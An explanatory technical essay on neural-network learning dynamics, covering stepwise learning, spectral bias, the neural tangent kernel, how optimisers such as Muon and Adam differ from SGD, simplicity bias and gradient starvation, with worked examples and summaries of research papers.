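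Attention heads can also switch on one by one. An attention head is the part of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, that relates positions in a sequence to each other. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on an analysis by Zhang and colleagues of a simplified, "linear" form of attention. Each sequence contains examples of a new linear rule, which the network has to apply to one more input. The features are the directions in which the inputs vary, each with a variance λ.

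Starting from small weights, one head grows along the direction with the largest variance while the others stay near zero. The loss drops, a plateau follows, and the next head takes the next direction. During each plateau, the active head's weight v follows approximately

τ × dv/dt = λ² × v².

The growth depends on v² because a head multiplies three sets of weights (value, key and query), so the error is multiplied by two factors instead of one, as in the linear network. According to this equation, a direction with twice the variance takes about a quarter of the time to learn. The analysis leaves out the softmax, the nonlinear normalisation that standard attention applies to its scores.

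### Means, then covariances, then finer statistics

One can also order a classifier's features by how much statistical detail they require. The average brightness of each pixel in a class is a simple statistic. Covariances, which describe how pairs of pixels vary together, are more complex, and relations among three or more pixels are more complex still. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) proposed that networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, learn to use these statistics in that order.

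The order can be derived for a single unit that separates two classes. When the weights are near zero, the update is the average product of target and input, so the weights first point along the difference between the class means. As the output grows, the spread of the inputs begins to affect the error signal, and the weights turn to account for the covariances within each class. Fourth-order statistics then turn the weights further, towards the direction that gives the best boundary. The boundary remains a straight line throughout, but its angle comes to depend on higher-order statistics of the data.

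This derivation doesn't carry over even to two-layer networks, so Refinetti and colleagues turned to an experiment. They trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained copies with the same starting weights on imitations of the dataset. The crudest imitation matched only the mean and covariance of each class. For about 50 steps, the network trained on it did as well on real photographs as the network trained on the real ones. The match lasted about 1,000 steps with images from a generative network and about 2,000 with images from a better one. A network that had already learned from another large image collection went through the same order faster, which suggests that the order doesn't arise just because random starting weights average over many pixels and so favour simple statistics.

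Two networks can be equally accurate without using the same features. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) trained networks on real images and then tested them on altered ones. In one experiment, they changed photographs of one class as little as possible to give them the mean and covariance of a second class. After about 1,000 steps, one type of network assigned over 40% of these images to the second class, compared with 10% by chance. By the end of training, networks often assigned such images to the second class at a rate below chance, so they had stopped relying on some of the features they learned first.

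For text, the corresponding statistics are the frequencies of single tokens (words or pieces of words), pairs, triples and so on. Belrose and colleagues tested language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters on artificial text that matched real text only in its token frequencies or only in its pair frequencies. The models became good at predicting the first kind before the second. On both kinds, their loss reached a low point after 64 to 256 training steps and then rose until about step 1,000. Later it fell again, apparently because the models had learned to pick up a text's statistics while processing it.

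Later work supports this order in language models. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Michaelov and colleagues in which models' predictions tracked the frequencies of single words very early in training, then pairs, then triples, across model sizes and architectures. Chang and Bergen found that, early in training, the network forms a part that predicts each word from the one before it. The early predictions of OpenFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are roughly flattened versions of its final ones, as if it learned one spatial dimension after another. This closely resembles learning mode by mode, but Biderman and colleagues say it is unclear which theory of simplicity bias, if any, explains it.

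They also raise the possibility that networks just learn frequent patterns first, and that frequent patterns in nature happen to be simple. The linear network fits that idea quite well. The order in which it learns modes depends on how strongly input and output are correlated, and a mode with a large singular value need not be simple in any other sense.

### Muon learns all modes at once

So far the weights have moved in proportion to the gradient. Many training runs use another optimiser, that is, another rule for turning gradients into weight changes. Muon, introduced in 2024, splits the averaged gradient of each weight matrix into modes and sets all their nonzero strengths to approximately 1 before taking the step. A mode with a weak gradient then moves about as fast as one with a strong gradient.

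Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, work out the consequences for the two-layer linear network. They use an idealised version, spectral gradient descent, which sets the strengths to exactly 1 and doesn't average gradients over time, and they credit the result to *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025). Starting from almost zero, a and b each grow at a constant rate of 1, so a mode's strength is

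u = t² until it reaches s.

Under the idealised Muon, all modes grow together, and each stops when it reaches its final strength s at time √s. In the example, the weak mode is complete at time 1 and the strong one at time 2. At time 1 both have strength 1, so output 1 is x₁ and output 2 is x₂. Gradient descent instead passes through a stage where both outputs are 2(x₁ + x₂). The idealised Muon is faster because it avoids the saddles, but avoiding them also removes the stepwise order.

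With steps of finite size, a completed mode's gradient is little more than noise, and the optimiser enlarges this noise to full size too. In simulations the weights then oscillated strongly, and averaging the gradients did not stop the oscillation.

For linear attention, Dragutinović and colleagues prove a similar result under stronger assumptions about the starting weights, under which all heads grow at the same time and rate. Directions with large variance still finish first because they need smaller final weights. A direction with variance λ takes time proportional to λ^(−1/3), so one with eight times the variance takes half as long.

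To see whether the loss of order affects what a nonlinear network relies on, they trained networks on images of handwritten digits, each with one bright pixel added whose position indicated the digit. They then tested the networks on images in which the pixel indicated a different digit from the one shown. The network trained with SGD ended up predicting the handwritten digit more often, and the one trained with Muon predicted the digit indicated by the pixel more often, although both had trained on the same data. The SGD-trained network also reached higher peak accuracy on images without the pixel.

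SGD did better than Muon on images without the pixel when the pixel had been dimmer in training, but Muon did better when it had been brighter. The linear theory would suggest this, because SGD puts most of its early learning into the stronger feature, which helps if that is the digit and hurts if it is the pixel, while Muon learns some of both. But the "strength" of a feature in these networks is an analogy. Dragutinović and colleagues chose curves for it by hand and compared their shape with the measured accuracies.

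Two other experiments test whether a network finds structure that several tasks share. In one, seven input sources each encode the numbers 1 to 4 in their own way, and a shared linear layer connects them to seven outputs. The network trained on 14 of the 49 combinations of source and output. With SGD, it also gave correct answers for the other 35, and its shared layer had a rank of about 4, as many dimensions as the task requires. With spectral gradient descent, it fitted the 14 combinations perfectly but failed on the rest. Presumably SGD first learns the modes that all combinations share, which leaves little error to drive the learning of a separate solution for each combination.

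In the other experiment, a small two-layer transformer with ordinary softmax attention learned to count in circles from 1 to 8 in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, it could also count in steps of −2 almost as well as in steps of 2. When trained with Muon, it did poorly on steps of −2 and used its two heads more equally. Presenting the training data in a planned order didn't fix the problem, but making the weights learn in a planned order helped, which is fairly direct evidence that the order of learning itself matters.

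These are all small tasks designed to have hidden structure. In other settings, learning all directions equally is an advantage. Dragutinović and colleagues note that earlier studies found Muon better at learning rare classes and facts, which SGD learns late. They also acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to train large models stably with plain SGD.

### Adam and the bent boundary

Adam is a much more common alternative to plain gradient descent than Muon. It divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the gradient's typical recent size. This evens out the size of updates across individual weights, whereas Muon does so across the modes of a matrix.

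*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods on data with two useful inputs, horizontal and vertical position. One class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends around the single cluster and uses both inputs.

In a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient flow, every hidden unit provably ends up pointing left or right, so the boundary is a straight line and the network's output doesn't depend on vertical position. Under Adam without its running averages, which uses only the sign of each gradient, the units that favour the right-hand class point diagonally up or down, and the boundary bends. This happens because, for a unit that leans slightly upwards, the vertical part of the gradient is small but positive,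 and taking the sign makes it as large as the horizontal part.

The proofs assume unlimited data, fixed output weights and an unusual loss whose error signals never shrink. With an ordinary loss and 5,000 examples, the boundaries had the same shapes, but the test accuracies of SGD and Adam differed by only 0.32 percentage points. The difference was much larger when a simple clue became misleading. In one task, zeros had a red patch in the corner, and ones and twos had a green patch. After Vasudeva and colleagues swapped the colours, a network trained with SGD got 66.6% right and one trained with Adam got 86%. The SGD network agreed with a linear model on 95.5% of the test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network.

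A harder task paired a handwritten digit, which matched the label 95% of the time, with a photograph of a car or truck, which always matched it. On the worst-performing group of test images, accuracy was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised these figures to 71.0% and 84.7%. So even the SGD network's hidden layers had learned a good deal about the vehicles, but its original output layer had hardly used that information.

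These results seem to contradict the bright-pixel experiment, in which SGD could do better than both Muon and Adam. The findings would be consistent if SGD favours whichever feature is stronger in the data, since the misleading clue was the stronger feature in some tasks and the weaker one in others. Vasudeva and colleagues add that a preference for simple features can help on new examples of the same kind as the training data.

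Adam does not remove every kind of order either. Belrose and colleagues trained most of their image networks with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and still found that the networks responded to means before covariances.

Changing the training data can also make a network learn features at more similar times. Gangavarapu and colleagues show that in linear attention, sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes each gradient at a point slightly uphill from the current weights, learns the features at more similar times than gradient descent does. Because this method needs a lot of computation, they looked for a substitute that needs less. They trained a small language model, found the examples whose loss stayed high, and added copies or variations of those examples to the training data of larger models. When they fine-tuned the larger models on mathematical problems with AdamW or Muon, accuracy rose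 by up to 18% in relative terms. Extra training on difficult examples might have helped anyway, so the gain is only weak evidence that learning the features more evenly was the cause.

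## Fitting a sum of sine waves: low frequencies first

A deep linear network learns the strongest part of its task first. When a nonlinear network fits a sum of sine waves, the frequency of each wave can affect the order of learning more than its amplitude does. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, using a target whose frequencies and amplitudes they could set freely.

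### Ten waves at once

Rahaman and colleagues used a network that takes a single number between 0 and 1 as input and has six layers of 256 ReLU units. The target was the sum of ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10, 15, ..., 50. They sampled this curve at 200 evenly spaced points and trained the network for 80,000 steps with Adam. They used all 200 points in every step, so that a random choice of examples could not affect the result. Every 100 steps they measured how much of each wave the network's output contained, as a fraction of that wave's amplitude in the target. They averaged these fractions over ten runs with different phases.

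When all ten waves had the same amplitude, the network fitted the low frequencies first. In a second version, the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest, so the highest frequency initially contributed 100 times as much to the squared loss as the lowest. The network still fitted the low frequencies first. This tendency is called spectral bias, or the frequency principle. Xu, Zhang and Xiao discovered it independently in 2018.

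The same thing happens with images of handwritten digits. Rahaman and colleagues trained a network to tell two digits apart, but added to the labels a sine wave that depended on the length of the image vector (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values). A slow wave spoiled the network's predictions of the true labels. With a fast wave, the error on the true labels first fell and then rose again, because the network learned the true labels before it learned the wave.

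Spectral bias can protect a network from noise, at least if training stops before the network fits it. *Spectral methods* (Belis, Bowles and colleagues, 2026) gives a statistical reason to trust high frequencies less. Estimating the Fourier components of a probability distribution from a finite sample produces about the same sampling error for every component. In a smooth distribution, the true components shrink as the frequency rises, so the high-frequency estimates are mostly error.

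### The neural tangent kernel

To see where the order comes from, consider how a training step on one example changes the output on another. With squared loss, a gradient step on example b changes each weight θ by −η × e_b × ∂f_b/∂θ, where f_b is the network's output on that example and e_b is its error (output minus target). The new weights also shift the output on any other example a, by about

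−η × K_ab × e_b, where K_ab = sum over all weights of (∂f_a/∂θ) × (∂f_b/∂θ).

The matrix K is the neural tangent kernel. Its entry for two examples is large if changing the weights affects both outputs in much the same way. Adding up the steps on all the examples and making them very small gives

de/dt = −K × e,

where e is the list of all the errors.

Suppose there are two training inputs, close together, with K₁₁ = K₂₂ = 1 and K₁₂ = 0.9. A step on one input then moves the output on the other 90% as far. The sum of the two errors shrinks at a rate of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and their difference at a rate of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The network therefore learns what the two targets have in common 19 times as fast as it learns how they differ. A high-frequency wave changes more between neighbouring points than a low-frequency wave does, so the network takes longer to learn it.

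With more examples, the error splits into modes in the same way. The modes are the eigenvectors of K, which are patterns of error that K multiplies by a number without changing their shape. That number is the eigenvalue λ. If K stays constant, the error in each mode follows

error at time t = initial error × exp(−λt).

Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026) derive this equation in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* and point out that K is constant only in the infinite-width limit, the lazy regime. In a network of ordinary size, K and its modes change as the weights move. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) prove in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* that training decomposes along these modes. They also show that very wide networks learn smoother patterns more easily when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere.

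The equation also explains the surprising result of the ten-wave experiment. At time t the network has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−λt) of each wave, which doesn't depend on the wave's amplitude. A wave with ten times the amplitude produces ten times the error, so the network learns it ten times as fast in absolute terms. But there is also ten times as much to learn, so amplitude doesn't change the time needed to learn a given fraction. In the deep linear network, strong modes were learned faster because the growing weights of each layer sped up learning in the other.

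However, the ten-wave network was not fully lazy. Rahaman and colleagues found that its weight matrices grew as it fitted higher frequencies, and they base a second explanation on this growth. A ReLU network's output is made of straight pieces, and the number of pieces and the steepest slope limit how strong its high-frequency components can be. A steep slope requires large weights, which gradient descent can only build up gradually.

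### How much longer a fast wave takes

For one simple network, the kernel's eigenvalues are known well enough to calculate how long the network takes to learn each frequency. *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (Macià and Nakamura, 2026) studies a single hidden layer of ReLU units that receive a number x between 0 and 1. Each unit outputs ReLU(x − z), so it switches on at its own point z. These points are spread evenly over the interval and stay fixed. Training changes only the output weights and the constant and slope of a linear function added to the output. The output is linear in all of these trained parameters, so the kernel is exactly constant during training.

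Suppose the target is sin(2πkx). Each ReLU unit adds a bend to the output at its point z, so the weight there has to equal the target's second derivative, whose amplitude is (2πk)². The gradient for that weight is the average of the error times ReLU(x − z). Taking this average amounts to integrating the error twice, which divides a wave of frequency k by (2πk)². A wave with twice the frequency therefore needs weights four times as large and produces gradients a quarter of the size, so it takes 16 times as long to learn.

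Macià and Nakamura show exactly how this happens: after n steps with learning rate ε, the error in mode j is (1 − 2ελ_j)ⁿ times its initial value, where the eigenvalue λ_j falls as 1/j⁴. By then, the network has fitted frequencies up to about the fourth root of εn. For the table, we assume that the error at frequency 5 takes 100 steps to shrink to 37% of its initial value (a factor of e).

| Frequency | Steps until 37% of the error remains | Error remaining after 1,600 steps |
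|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | practically none |
| 10 | 1,600 | 37% |
| 20 | 25,600 | 94% |
| 50 | 1,000,000 | 99.8% |

A sine wave with ten times the frequency takes 10,000 times as long to fit. The fourth power is specific to this model, and other networks have other exponents. For example, if training also moved the points z, each move would add a small step to the output instead of a bend. Steps contain more high frequencies than bends, so in the lazy regime the eigenvalues would fall only as 1/k², and ten times the frequency would take 100 times as long.

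The kernel also determines what the finished network does between the training points. On a training grid with a spacing of 1/200, waves with frequencies 5 and 205 have the same values at every point. A lazy network with more units than training points, starting from zero output, fits such data with a mixture of the two waves, roughly in proportion to their eigenvalues. With the fourth-power rule, the mixture contains about 2.8 million times as much of the slow wave as of the fast one. Spectral bias is therefore also an inductive bias, since it affects which function the network ends up with as well as the order in which it learns frequencies, and training for longer doesn't remove it.

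### Activation functions and Fourier features

The shape of the activation function matters because the network builds its output from copies of that shape. Macià and Nakamura also analyse units with the activation e^(−|x|), a symmetrical peak that falls towards zero on both sides, and find the same fourth power as with ReLU. The two functions look very different, but each has one sharp corner, which determines how much high-frequency content a unit can supply.

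Smooth activation functions, which have no corners, tend to strengthen the bias toward low frequencies. In *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I*, Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used this bias to find correlation functions in physics, which describe how strongly a quantum field at one point is related to the field at others. They gave small networks a symmetry relating the function's values at z and 1 − z, the function's behaviour near zero, and its value at a single point. Infinitely many functions meet these conditions, but in all their examples the trained networks came within a few per cent of the physically correct one. The smooth activations tanh and GELU gave smoother functions and better results than ReLU.

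Units that output a sine of their input can have the opposite effect, since one unit can swing many times across the input range. In 2020, Sitzmann and colleagues trained networks with sine units and networks with ReLU units to represent three-dimensional shapes and scenes, and the sine units reproduced more detail. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) describes the experiment.

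Changing the input instead of the network can also reduce the bias toward low frequencies. Fourier features replace the input x with the sines and cosines of many multiples of x. This makes the network's inputs for two neighbouring points quite different, so a training step on one has less effect on the other. If this lowers K₁₂ from 0.9 to 0.1 in the two-point example, the rates become 1.1 and 0.9 instead of 1.9 and 0.1, and the bias nearly disappears. The *Lecture notes* also include a well-known 2020 demonstration by Tancik and colleagues, in which a network learns a picture by predicting each pixel's colour from its position. The picture came out blurry when the input was the plain coordinates, but Fourier features allowed the network to represent the fine details.

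However, the network fills the gaps between training points only because a gradient step on one point also changes the output at neighbouring points. If K₁₂ fell to zero, the network would fit every training point equally fast but learn nothing about the points in between.

### Second-order training

The differences in speed arise because gradient descent moves further in directions where the gradient is larger. Second-order methods also take the curvature of the loss into account and enlarge the steps in flat directions. Jiang and colleagues work out what this does to the modes. With the Levenberg–Marquardt method, a mode's rate changes from λ to

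λ/(μ + λ),

where μ is a number that the user chooses. For μ = 1, eigenvalues of 100 and 1 give rates of 0.99 and 0.5, so a hundredfold difference in speed becomes a twofold one. An eigenvalue of 0.01 still gives a rate of only about 0.01, so modes with eigenvalues far below μ remain slow. As μ approaches zero, the method turns into Gauss–Newton, which gives all modes the same rate. The exceptions are modes with eigenvalues below a numerical cutoff, which it doesn't learn at all.

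To test this, they trained a network with 80 hidden units on a sum of three sine waves. With plain gradient descent, the low-frequency errors shrank fastest. With Gauss–Newton, the errors at the first ten frequencies shrank at nearly the same exponential rate, and Levenberg–Marquardt came closer to this as μ decreased. The advantage ended when the network left the lazy regime and the equations no longer applied. Both methods need much more computation per step than gradient descent.

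Muon's effect on frequencies is harder to predict, because the modes of a weight matrix are not the modes of the kernel.

### Uneven, correlated and curved data

The kernel has one row for every training example, so its eigenvalues depend on where the examples lie. The network learns faster in regions with more data. With fixed biases, it learns any given frequency about 16 times as fast in a region with 16 times as many points. By the fourth-power rule, it reaches twice the frequency there in the same time.

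Correlated inputs can produce spectral bias in networks that would otherwise have little of it. Zeng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting*, study Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which replace the weight on each connection with a trainable curve. Each curve is made of short pieces, and each piece affects only a small part of the input range. Earlier theory had shown that these networks learn fast and slow waves at similar rates, but it assumed independent inputs.

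In forecasting, the inputs are successive values of the same series, which are usually similar. If two inputs have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, their correlation matrix has eigenvalues of 1.9 and 0.1, just like the kernel of the two neighbouring points. Zeng and colleagues show, with an approximate calculation, that this spread in eigenvalues leads to a spread in the network's learning speeds. In their experiments on artificial series, the networks learned high frequencies less well as the correlation increased. Applying a cosine transform to the inputs, which makes them less correlated, removed much of the bias. The architecture was the same throughout, so the correlation is very likely the cause.

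The shape of the data can also weaken the bias. Rahaman and colleagues placed the training points on a flower-shaped curve in the plane and defined the target as a sum of waves along the curve, with frequencies from 20 to 200. The network received the two coordinates of each point. It learned the high frequencies slowly when the curve was a circle, but faster on curves with more petals. Along a curve with many petals, the coordinates swing back and forth many times, so a function that varies slowly across the plane can vary quickly along the curve.

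### When a middle frequency comes first

Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026) argue in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* that networks favour the principal modes of the data, the patterns that account for most of the variation among the inputs. In their view, networks learn low frequencies first only when these patterns vary slowly.

Their proof takes the network's width to infinity, then its depth. The starting weights must have a critical size, at which differences between inputs survive through any number of layers. In this limit, the neural tangent kernel becomes proportional to the correlation between the network's responses to two inputs. If the inputs are not too large, that correlation is close to the similarity of the inputs themselves. The kernel then has nearly the same modes as the dataset, and the network learns the modes with the most variation first. Similarly,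 enlarging an input to the single linear unit made the unit learn it earlier.

As an example, they send a one-dimensional input through random Fourier features whose frequencies follow a bell curve with centre μ and width σ. The eigenvalue for a wave of frequency ω is then proportional to

exp(−(ω − μ)²/2σ²) + exp(−(ω + μ)²/2σ²).

With μ = 20 and σ = 5, this is 1 for frequency 20, about 0.14 for frequencies 10 and 30, and about 0.0007 for frequency 0. So the network should learn frequency 20 first and about 1,500 times as fast as the constant part of the target.

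With μ = 0, the network again learns low frequencies first, but the learning speed no longer follows a power of the frequency. For σ = 10, frequency 50 takes about 240,000 times as long to learn as frequency 5, compared with 10,000 times as long in the network with fixed biases.

The middle-frequency result was calculated for lazy networks. The numerical tests compare the kernel with the correlations at the start of training, and the two match very well when the initial weight matrices are orthogonal. The proof covers activations such as tanh and sine but not ReLU, so it doesn't apply directly to the ten-wave network.

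### Training, architecture or data

Researchers disagree about why trained networks so often end up with simple functions. One possible reason is spectral bias, the tendency of gradient descent to learn slowly varying functions first. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) proposes that the reason is the architecture instead. The parameter-function map assigns to each setting of the weights the function that the network computes. If most settings yield simple functions, then even random weights would probably give a simple function, and so would most settings that fit the training data.

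The argument relies on a theorem from algorithmic information theory that describes what form a preference for simple functions would take. The theorem doesn't prove that any particular map has this preference, so the question needs experiments. *Neural Redshift* (2024) finds experimentally that networks with random weights already compute simple functions.

A third possibility is that natural data favour simple patterns. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, measured spectral bias in modern image classifiers and found that this bias is sensitive to the low frequencies that dominate natural images. However, changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall, but lower frequencies near the examples of each class.

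In the ten-wave experiment, the network learned the slow waves first even though the inputs were evenly spaced and the fast waves were at least as strong as the slow ones. Natural data therefore can't be the whole explanation. The data still matter, as the flower-shaped curve and the correlated time series show.

Training can't be the whole explanation either, because random networks favor low frequencies without any training. Rahaman and colleagues found a related effect in trained networks that had fitted a sum of waves. Moving all the weights a small distance in a random direction distorted the high-frequency parts of the output much more than the low-frequency parts. Producing a high-frequency wave evidently requires many weights to be precisely coordinated, and only a small fraction of all weight settings achieve this.

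That fraction doesn't determine the order of learning, though. Training the same architecture on the same data with Gauss–Newton largely removes the order, so the order must depend on how gradient descent moves through the weights. In lazy networks, one calculation combines all three explanations. The architecture and random starting weights determine how similarly the network treats any two inputs, the dataset determines which pairs enter the kernel, and under gradient descent the kernel's eigenvalues determine the learning speeds.

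For rich networks there is no such calculation, so it is harder to predict which function they will learn. Jiang and colleagues report a case where the result depended on the optimiser. They trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. With Adam, it reached 100% accuracy on new examples, but with a version of Gauss–Newton it stopped at 45%. Switching to Adam afterwards raised its accuracy to 100%. If the number of weight settings that produce each function decided which one the network learned, any optimiser that fitted the training data should have given much the same result. Jiang and colleagues suspect that Gauss–Newton keeps the network close to the lazy regime. The difference would then come from the features that the network failed to learn, and only indirectly from the order of the frequencies.

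## An image with two valid clues: the network uses the simpler one

To fit a sum of sine waves completely, a network has to learn every wave, even if the fast ones take a long time. In classification, one feature may be enough to label every training example correctly, so the network can reach a very low loss without learning any other. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues built a dataset to test which features networks use in that situation in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020).

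### Digits joined to photographs

Each image in the dataset has a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection in one half and a small CIFAR-10 photograph in the other. Every image in one class pairs a 0 with a car, and every image in the other pairs a 1 with a truck. Either half is enough to tell the classes apart, although the photographs are harder to classify. GoogLeNet, a standard image network, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

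A network that labels the joined images correctly could be using either half or both. To find out which, Shah and colleagues replaced one half of each test image with the same half of another image, chosen at random regardless of class. The new half still looks like an ordinary digit or photograph, but it is unrelated to the label.

They did this with four convolutional networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121), each trained on 50,000 joined images. They then measured how well the outputs still separated the two classes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The scores were between 0.50 and 0.54 when the digits were scrambled, but every network still scored 1.00 when the photographs were scrambled. Scrambling the photographs also hardly changed the outputs, so a truck next to a 0 did not make the networks less confident. Two other combinations of digits and photographs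 gave the same results.

### Simplicity as a number of cuts

Most people would agree that a 0 and a 1 are easier to tell apart than a car and a truck. To define simplicity for artificial data, Shah and colleagues count the fewest straight pieces needed to form the best boundary that uses only the feature in question. Their simplest feature is a number that is negative for one class and positive for the other, so a single cut at zero separates the classes. Their complex features, called "slabs", are numbers for which the two classes alternate in bands, so separating five bands takes four cuts.

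When every feature predicted the label perfectly, the networks used only the simplest one. Networks with 2,000 hidden units did this even when the data had 249 complex features and one simple one. Once the simple feature was removed, the networks reached 100% accuracy from the same number of examples, so they were able to learn the complex slab features.

Shah and colleagues tried most of their possible remedies on the artificial data. Replacing SGD with Adam or RMSProp made no difference, and neither did trying four activation functions, dropout, weight decay, or starting weights between a tenth and ten times the usual size. Combining several networks did not help, because each relied on the same simple feature. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it, failed on both the artificial data and the joined images.

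A network that already relied on slabs still used them to some extent after more training on data that also contained a simple feature. Gradient descent can therefore keep part of a solution that uses slabs, but it did not find one from random starting weights.

The networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less accurate. In another artificial dataset, the simple feature was uninformative for 10% of the examples, so it allowed at most 95% accuracy, while any slab allowed 100%. Shah and colleagues tried 180 combinations of training settings, and the best networks still used only the simple feature, classifying about 95% of the test examples correctly. Their accuracy on the training examples was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had memorised many of the examples that the simple feature could not classify instead of learning the slabs.

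### The head start of the simple feature

The correlation rule explains part of this preference. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and the simple input equals y. The slab input is 0 when y is −1, and +1 or −1 with equal probability when y is +1. Early in training, the update depends on the average of y times the input. This average is 1 for the simple input and 0 for the slab input, because the slab's positive and negative values cancel. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses this contrast to explain a theorem by Shah and colleagues.

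A ReLU unit can still learn from the slab input, because it only learns from examples that activate it. If its slab weight is slightly positive, it is active more often when the slab input is +1 than −1, and the products no longer cancel. But this imbalance is roughly proportional to the slab weight, which starts near zero, while the weight on the simple input grows at a steady rate from the first step.

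Shah and colleagues analyze a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and fixed output weights. Every input except the simple one and the slab is noise. They prove that the weights on the simple input become larger than those on the slab by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs.

The proof uses the hinge loss, which depends on each example's margin, the label times the output. A large positive margin means a confident correct answer. An example's error signal stays at full size until its margin reaches 1, then drops to zero. The proof covers only steps at which every margin is still below 1, so its explanation of why the simple feature gets ahead does not involve shrinking error signals.

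### Gradient starvation

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, argue that the other features fail to catch up because the error signals shrink. The name comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which used it for frequent features that slow down the learning of rarer ones. Classifiers with two classes usually train with the logistic loss,

loss = ln(1 + e^(−m)),

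where m is the margin. The derivative of this loss with respect to the output has size 1/(1 + e^m), which is the sigmoid function of −m. This number multiplies the example's contribution to every weight's gradient.

| Margin | Size of the error signal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.0025 |

Suppose the digit alone has raised the margin to 4. The photograph still predicts the label as well as before, but each example now contributes only about 1/28 as much to the photograph's gradient as it did at the start. That gradient keeps shrinking if the digit raises the margin further.

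The digit's own gradient shrinks by the same factor, so the shrinking doesn't favour either feature directly. It does preserve the lead of whichever feature grew first. The two-layer linear network shows how large that lead can be. Let the easy input equal the label and the hard input equal half the label, and give each its own hidden unit with a starting strength of 0.001. With logistic loss, the strengths u₁ (easy) and u₂ (hard) follow

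τ × du₁/dt = 2u₁/(1 + e^m)

τ × du₂/dt = u₂/(1 + e^m).

The easy feature always grows at twice the relative rate of the hard one, so

u₂/0.001 = √(u₁/0.001).

When u₁ reaches 4, u₂ is only 0.063. For u₂ to reach 1, u₁ would have to reach 1,000, and the error signal is practically zero at a margin that large. The hard feature would have reached a margin of 4 if trained alone, in about twice the time the easy one takes, but it never does when the easy feature is also present.

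Pezeshki and colleagues prove a narrower result for a lazy network trained on two classes with logistic loss and weight decay. The two features are weakly coupled modes of the network's response to the training data, and one is stronger than the other. Under these conditions, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The theorem covers the optimum that training approaches, not the speed of learning. With squared loss, a lazy network learns its modes independently, so strengthening one mode does not reduce the response to a weaker one.

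They also show the effect on points in a plane, using a network with 500 hidden ReLU units. When no straight line could separate the two classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the data. Longer training, dropout and Adam did not restore the curved boundary, although Vasudeva and colleagues did get a bent boundary with Adam on different data.

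As a remedy, Pezeshki and colleagues replace weight decay with a penalty on the squared outputs, which they call spectral decoupling. The penalty keeps the margins small, so the error signals stay larger. They tested it on coloured digits, where the colour agreed with the label in 80% or 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. A network with standard training got 23.7% of the test images right, and one trained with the penalty got 68.4%. The highest possible score was 75%, because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong.

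When Pezeshki and colleagues removed the digits and left only the colours, both networks got 9.4%. The network trained with the penalty had therefore learned the misleading colour too, but it had also learned the shapes of the digits. However, the researchers used the test images to choose the strength of the penalty, so 68.4% is probably better than one could expect without knowing how the colour clue will fail.

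### Never learned, or learned and not used

Scrambling the photographs shows that they don't affect the output, but the hidden layers might still distinguish cars from trucks. Vasudeva and colleagues retrained only the last layer and found that the hidden layers did distinguish them, but the digit matched the label in only 95% of their images. Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, also tested digits that always matched the label. In that case, retraining worked about as well with the hidden layers of a network trained only on digits. The original network therefore seems to have learned little or nothing specific to vehicles.

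Gradient starvation would explain this difference. Suppose the digit is wrong in 5% of the images and the network uses only the digit. The digit's weight stops growing when the margin on regular images reaches about 2.9. At that margin, the error signal is 0.05 on regular images and 0.95 on the exceptions, where the digit is wrong, and the two groups' total effects on the digit's weight cancel. The photograph is right in every image, so the two groups' effects on its weights add up, and the average error signal is 0.095. This is about a fifth of the initial 0.5, and it stays there unless the network learns the photographs or memorises the exceptions. If the digit is right in every image, there are no exceptions and the average falls towards zero.

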